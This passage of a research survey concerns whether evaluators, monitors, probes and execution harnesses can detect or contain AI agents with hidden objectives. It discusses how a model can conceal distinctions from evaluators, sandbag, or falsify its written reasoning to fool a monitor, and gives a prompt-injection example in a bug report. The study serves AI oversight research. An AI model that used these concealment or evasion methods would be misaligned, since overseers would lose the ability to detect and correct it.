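V ≤ √( 2 · I(Z; T) ),

where V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. If the signal points to the right setting 60% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.020, so no probability can differ by more than about 0.20.

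The bound is less reassuring when the signal is rare but reliable. Suppose one real task in a thousand has a feature that no test has, such as a payment that clears. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees this feature passes every test. Its V is just 0.001, but if it handles 10,000 tasks a day, it gets about ten chances to misbehave. Evaluators who want realistic tests therefore have to look for rare features as well as common ones.

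### What an evaluator can tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes an evaluator's limits by its *partition*, which groups together all the inputs it cannot tell apart. In one example, each of 20 inputs is a worked solution with either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. An evaluator that reads only the final answer sorts them into ten groups of two. It then gives an *echo test*, sending an input and accepting any reply it cannot distinguish from that input.

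A model that reads both the reasoning and the answer can pass by always replying with a valid solution that has the same final answer. Its 20 replies are identical to those of a model that ignores the reasoning, so the evaluator cannot tell the two models apart. A model that misreads 8 as 3 has to give the same reply to two inputs that differ only in that digit, so it fails on one of them.

Mahran proves that this asymmetry is general. A model that makes every distinction the evaluator makes can pass every test the evaluator can grade, provided each input has an acceptable reply, and can conceal any further distinctions it makes. A model that treats two inputs as the same when the evaluator distinguishes them fails the echo test once the evaluator has tried both. An evaluator who treated failure as a sign of concealment would therefore flag the model that honestly misreads and pass the model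 that hides how it reads the reasoning.

More discerning evaluators help only when concealment is imperfect. A model that makes every distinction a weaker model makes could imitate it exactly, and no evaluator that observes only behaviour could then tell the two apart. The result guarantees only that a suitable rule for replying exists. The model would still have to find that rule and know how the weaker model behaves.

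Imitation appears to be imperfect in practice. Mahran cites Tice and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform. The models' scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem covers a fixed model and adding noise changes the model.

The theory also treats distinctions as all or nothing, although real perception is graded. Its guarantee of catching a weak model requires the evaluator to try every input, which is infeasible. Finally, the theory assumes that each reply depends only on the current input. A switch like h is a memory of earlier inputs, so the theory covers the file-handling agent only if a whole run counts as a single input.

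#### Extra monitors and channels under the agent's control

By Mahran's criterion, adding a monitor improves what the monitors can jointly distinguish exactly when it separates two situations that none of the others separates. Three copies of the same judge distinguish no more than one does. In the example with the worked solutions, adding a second evaluator who reads only the reasoning helps because the two evaluators together can tell all 20 inputs apart. A model that still always replies with valid reasoning now fails on the ten flawed solutions. A model that really cannot read the reasoning also fails on them, so the evaluators still do not know which of the two models they have.

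An agent may control one of the channels through which the evaluator observes it, such as its written reasoning. Mahran proves that the agent can then make the evaluator mistake situation s for situation s′ exactly when the controlled channel is the only one whose reading differs between them. Suppose the file-handling agent writes a report after each round. If the server's log shows copies, the agent cannot hide a copy by leaving it out of the report, because no possible round would fit both the log and the report. If the log shows only reads and writes, the agent can hide the copy this way, because only the report could reveal it.

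This result holds only if the evaluator compares the channels with one another and falsifying one channel does not disturb the rest. The second condition often fails for written reasoning, because the reasoning and the answer come from one computation, so a model that distorts its reasoning may also spoil its answer. Mahran cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read both the reasoning and the answer. The monitor missed 2–6% of successful attempts to underperform when the models had no information about it, and 16–36% when they did.

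#### Internal states

Researchers can also read a network's internal activations with a *probe*, a small program that extracts one kind of information from them. Santos-Grueiro recommends adding these readings to the record, because two policies that act alike in every test may still compute their actions differently. In the waiting variant, no sensor on external events makes the switch diagnosable, but a probe that always gave different readings for states 0 and 3 would.

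A probe that finds no hidden objective does not show that the agent has none. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model represents them differently, but Mahran shows that the model may also represent them differently when the readings are the same, unless the probe loses no information. A probe is an independent channel only to the extent that the agent cannot shape the activations the probe reads. The developer must also know which readings indicate a deviation. Agents trained to deviate can supply examples, but their internal states may differ from those of an agent that acquired its hidden objective another way. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools are good enough for robust guarantees.

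### Whether undecidability matters for a finite agent

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a fully general AI system. The argument proceeds by closing off one escape route after another:

- With unlimited inputs and memory, Rice's theorem applies. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.
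- With finite hardware, Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies. No algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures, so none can certify safety across all finite configurations.
- If the system rewrites itself, the new question is whether rewriting preserves its safety. This is again a property of the function that the program computes, so Rice's theorem applies once more.

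An agent with fixed weights, a limited context window and a fixed amount of memory is a single finite system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether such a system is safe. Neither theorem prevents an overseer from reaching a verdict about one system, or about a class of systems designed to be easy to check.

The obstacle for a bounded agent is its size, since one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of eight billion possible states. The paper also proves that checking a single finite system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, similar to the results for opacity in earlier sections. Assuming that P and PSPACE differ would rule out only polynomial-time methods, so the paper goes too far when it claims that no sub-exponential method can exist under that assumption.

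Another part of the argument does apply to bounded agents. If a verifier always inspects the same set of inputs, it gives the same verdict on a safe agent and on a copy made unsafe by changing its response to one input outside that set. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, so any practical test leaves out almost all of them.

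Gumbau Mezquita also considers whether one AI system could supervise another. A supervisor weaker than the agent will miss some violations, while an equally powerful one needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. This argument assumes the supervisor has to predict what the agent would do. A much simpler supervisor is enough if it only decides which of the agent's actions take effect.

### Making the interface fit the model

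In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) place a supervisor of this kind between a language model and its tools. The model proposes tool calls, and a Petri net tracks what has happened. Approvals and budgets are tokens in the net. A call goes through only if it matches a transition in the net, a separate validator accepts its arguments, the tokens it needs are present, and the supervisor permits it.

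In the main example, an agent tests and releases software. An instruction hidden in a bug report might persuade it to deploy immediately, but the deployment call fails without an approval token. Each deployment also consumes its token, so the agent cannot use one approval twice.

The supervisor cannot block tool results, human decisions or incidents, so it has to keep the system out of any state from which one of these could lead to a forbidden state. Gu and Zhu found that this rules out a rollout that the supervisor cannot stop once it has begun, since an incident might freeze all releases before the new version goes live. A two-phase rollout solves the problem by giving the supervisor a second step that it can block.

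The harness reverses the modelling problem. A model learned from recordings has to be large enough to contain every real run. With the harness, the modeller writes down the permitted runs and the software blocks the others. Gu and Zhu prove that safety in the net then carries over to the running system, by induction on its steps, under four assumptions. They also show that none of the four is dispensable:

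| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The net's starting state matches the system's | The net starts with an approval that no human gave |
| Each step in the system matches the net's step | The interface treats a call that deletes the production database as one that deletes a test copy |
| Every state that the net allows is safe in reality | The modeller forgot to forbid the states in which credentials leak |
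| Nothing bypasses the harness | The agent deploys directly from a command line, or nobody reports an incident that freezes releases |

The harness stops admitting calls and alerts a human if it observes an event that the net does not allow for, but it cannot do this for events it does not observe.

The guarantee covers which actions occur, in what order and how often, but not their content. An approved release may contain a backdoor that the tests and the human reviewer missed. The guarantee also does not reveal the agent's objective, because the net permits the same runs whatever that objective is. Unless the overseer has a narrower model of loyal behaviour, any permitted record could have come from a loyal agent. The harness prevents the acts that its modeller thought to forbid, but it does not detect or prevent the adoption of a hidden objective.

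A harness that never approves copying would keep the files safe from the file-handling agent even after the switch. The overseer would no longer see the copy that used to expose the agent, but the harness also logs the requests it refuses. If loyal agents never request to copy a file, a single refused request reveals the switch. An agent that knows this can avoid making the request, but then it won't copy any files.

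### Applications to language-model agents so far

None of the works discussed here applies a diagnosability or opacity theorem to a language-model agent. Mahran mentions opacity in an appendix as an analogous idea. Gu and Zhu use supervisory control, from the same field, but their supervisor always knows the exact state of the net, so it never has to estimate that state from partial observations. Yin's 2026 overview explains that most of the theory requires an explicit model, and lists opacity based on data and the privacy of language models as directions for future research.

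Research on learned agents also uses the word "diagnosability", but with a different meaning. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces AgentChaosBench, a benchmark that injects faults into an agent's tool calls, model calls, guardrails and messages to other agents. A diagnosis method must then identify each fault's type and location from the logs, which the baseline language models did with low accuracy. The benchmark measures how well a method diagnoses a chosen set of injected faults, so even a perfect score would not show that every possible fault must become visible within a fixed number of events.
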